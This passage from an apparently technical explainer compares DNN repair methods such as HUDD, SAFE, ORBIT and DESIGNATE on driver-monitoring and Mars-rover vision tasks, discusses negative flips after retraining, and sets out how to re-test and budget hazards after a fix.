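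SAFE uses the same formula for the total but selects the images closest to the clusters' core points. It leaves out images unlike any known cluster, because they would not improve accuracy on the test set. A safety team should inspect some of these excluded images, since they may show scenarios the test set lacks.

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that label the same number of randomly chosen images. One retrains on all of them and the other only on those the DNN got wrong. The table shows accuracy on the test set and includes only the better baseline for each DNN.

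| DNN | Before | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD beat the better baseline by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. For head pose, accuracy rose by 24.1 points with HUDD and by 22.7 with random images, so the clusters contributed little of the gain. SAFE did better than HUDD on all six DNNs, and the difference was statistically significant for five. SAFE's largest lead was on face landmarks, which may be partly because it selected more images to label (659, compared with 502 for HUDD).

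Neither paper reports what happens if the DNN trains for longer on its original data. One of the head-pose baselines suggests that this omission matters. According to the HUDD paper, the DNN got an average of only 12.7 of the 481 random images wrong, yet retraining on copies of those images raised accuracy to 66.73 per cent. The figure of 12.7 is odd, since a DNN with 44 per cent accuracy should get about 269 of 481 similar images wrong. An auditor would need the original data to resolve the discrepancy.

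The researchers also measured accuracy on the test set whose failures had formed the clusters, which may favour HUDD and SAFE. After HUDD's retraining, the head-pose DNN still failed on about 900 of 2,825 images, and the gaze DNN's failures fell only from 5,371 to about 5,000 of 132,630 images.

### How much the extra training does by itself

Attaoui and Pastore included the missing comparison when they retrained their Mars DNN. They trained it for another 100 epochs, either on the original data alone or with generated images added, and measured mIoU on the 966 real test images.

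| Training | 5th percentile | Median | Third quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DNN | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Further training, original data only | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| With images from random settings | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| With images from ORBIT (four versions) | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| With images from DESIGNATE | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

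The second row shows that further training alone raised the 5th percentile from 0.01 to 0.17. With ORBIT's images it reached about 0.20, so the images account for at most a fifth of the improvement. This matters for the budget because extra training requires only computing time, while a team without label maps would have to label every generated image by hand.

Attaoui and Pastore suggest that if critical failures occur below an mIoU of 0.10, raising the 5th percentile from 0.11 (the result with random images) to 0.20 may eliminate most of them. But about 48 of the 966 images still score below roughly 0.20, and the lowest score is still 0.00. The scores also don't show whether the remaining errors are missed rocks or blurred horizons.

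The evidence for generated images is much stronger on city streets. When Attaoui and colleagues retrained a DNN with DESIGNATE's images, the 5th percentile of the overlap for cars rose from 0.00 to 0.34. With further training alone, it stayed at 0.00.

### New failures after a fix

After retraining with ORBIT's images, the average score in the Mars experiment rose, but the third quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.66 or 0.67. A quartile can fall only if the scores of some images fall, so the retrained DNNs must do worse on some images that the original handled well.

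For a classifier, an image that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a *negative flip*, and the reverse is a *positive flip*. The change in accuracy is the difference between their rates:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{positive flip rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

Two updates can have the same overall effect but cause different numbers of negative flips. In an example from *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025), one update causes negative flips on 1 of 10 samples and the other on 3 of 10. Negative flips typically occur near the boundaries between classes, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), so a fix for one borderline case may disturb others nearby.

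*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods, including HUDD, on five image-classification tasks, using separate images for repair and for the final test. HUDD was in the best group for accuracy and for the share of errors it fixed, but eight other methods ranked better on negative flips, which are images classified correctly before the repair and wrongly after it. On photographs of faces, these made up 1.32 per cent of the test images, or about 26 of 1,976. HUDD also ranked last for resistance to small, deliberate changes to the image. None of the 16 methods combined the best repair results with higher accuracy and no loss in other properties.

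Preventing every negative flip can leave almost nothing repaired. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al., 2025) describes repairs to a DNN that sorts images of cars into seven classes. Engineers at Fujitsu and a colleague adjusted a small number of the network's weights and tried 66 settings, ten times each. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid negative flips. For front and back views, they could avoid negative flips, but accuracy improved only slightly. When they tried to rule out negative flips on both training and test images, they repaired very few images, sometimes one or none.

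Their search gave every repair equal weight, so it favoured errors that were easy to fix or had many similar cases. Nakagawa and colleagues warn that this can neglect rare or difficult cases, which may matter most for safety. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises other methods, which train the new model to imitate the old one, combine several models, or cap the negative flip rate. A cap on the rate is not enough for a rover, because a single new missed rock may be unacceptable even where ten new phantom rocks would be tolerable.

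### The second round

After retraining, the rover team should first test the treated scenario on images that it used neither for training nor for choosing the remedy. If the team relies on retraining alone and needs to reduce the error rate for large rocks from 0.4 to 0.04, the DNN would have to make no such error on 74 randomly generated images that fit the description for the team to be 95 per cent confident of having succeeded. If the DNN fails on any of them and the team retrains it, the next test needs a new set of images.

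The team should then check for new errors elsewhere, including in scenarios it has already accepted. It can run both versions of the DNN on the same large set of images and compare their outputs. Where the two label maps agree, performance has not changed, so the team only has to check where they differ. This finds new errors with little effort but misses errors that both versions share.

The team should also repeat the ORBIT search, because the old archive contains images on which the old DNN seemed likely to fail. It can compare the two versions by clustering their failures together and counting how many in each cluster come from each version. SAFE suits this well because its features come from a separate network that stays the same. HUDD's heatmaps come from the DNN itself, so retraining changes the distances between images.

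Suppose both versions label the same random set of simulated images, and the pooled failures form these clusters:

| Cluster | Failures of the old DNN | Failures of the new DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Large rocks labelled as bedrock | 40 | 3 |
| Sand labelled as rock | 60 | 58 |
| Half-buried rocks labelled as soil | 2 | 15 |

Total failures fall from 102 to 76, but the half-buried rocks need a new hazard estimate. The team would have missed this if it had compared only the totals or the number of clusters.

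An earlier acceptance can also expire when the DNN stays the same:

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New planner or higher speed | the chance that each error leads to a hazard |
| New camera or camera position | error rates and clusters, and the chance of a hazard if the view ahead changes |
| New operating area | exposure, and error rates if the ground or light looks different |
| New DNN | error rates and clusters, and how long errors persist while driving |

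Because all scenarios share one budget, a change to one can affect whether another is accepted. If a new route has 0.3 distant rocks per kilometre instead of 0.2, their rate rises from 0.0006 to 0.0009. This still fits the budget, but leaves only 0.0001 for the large rocks, whose rate is 0.0004 even after treatment.
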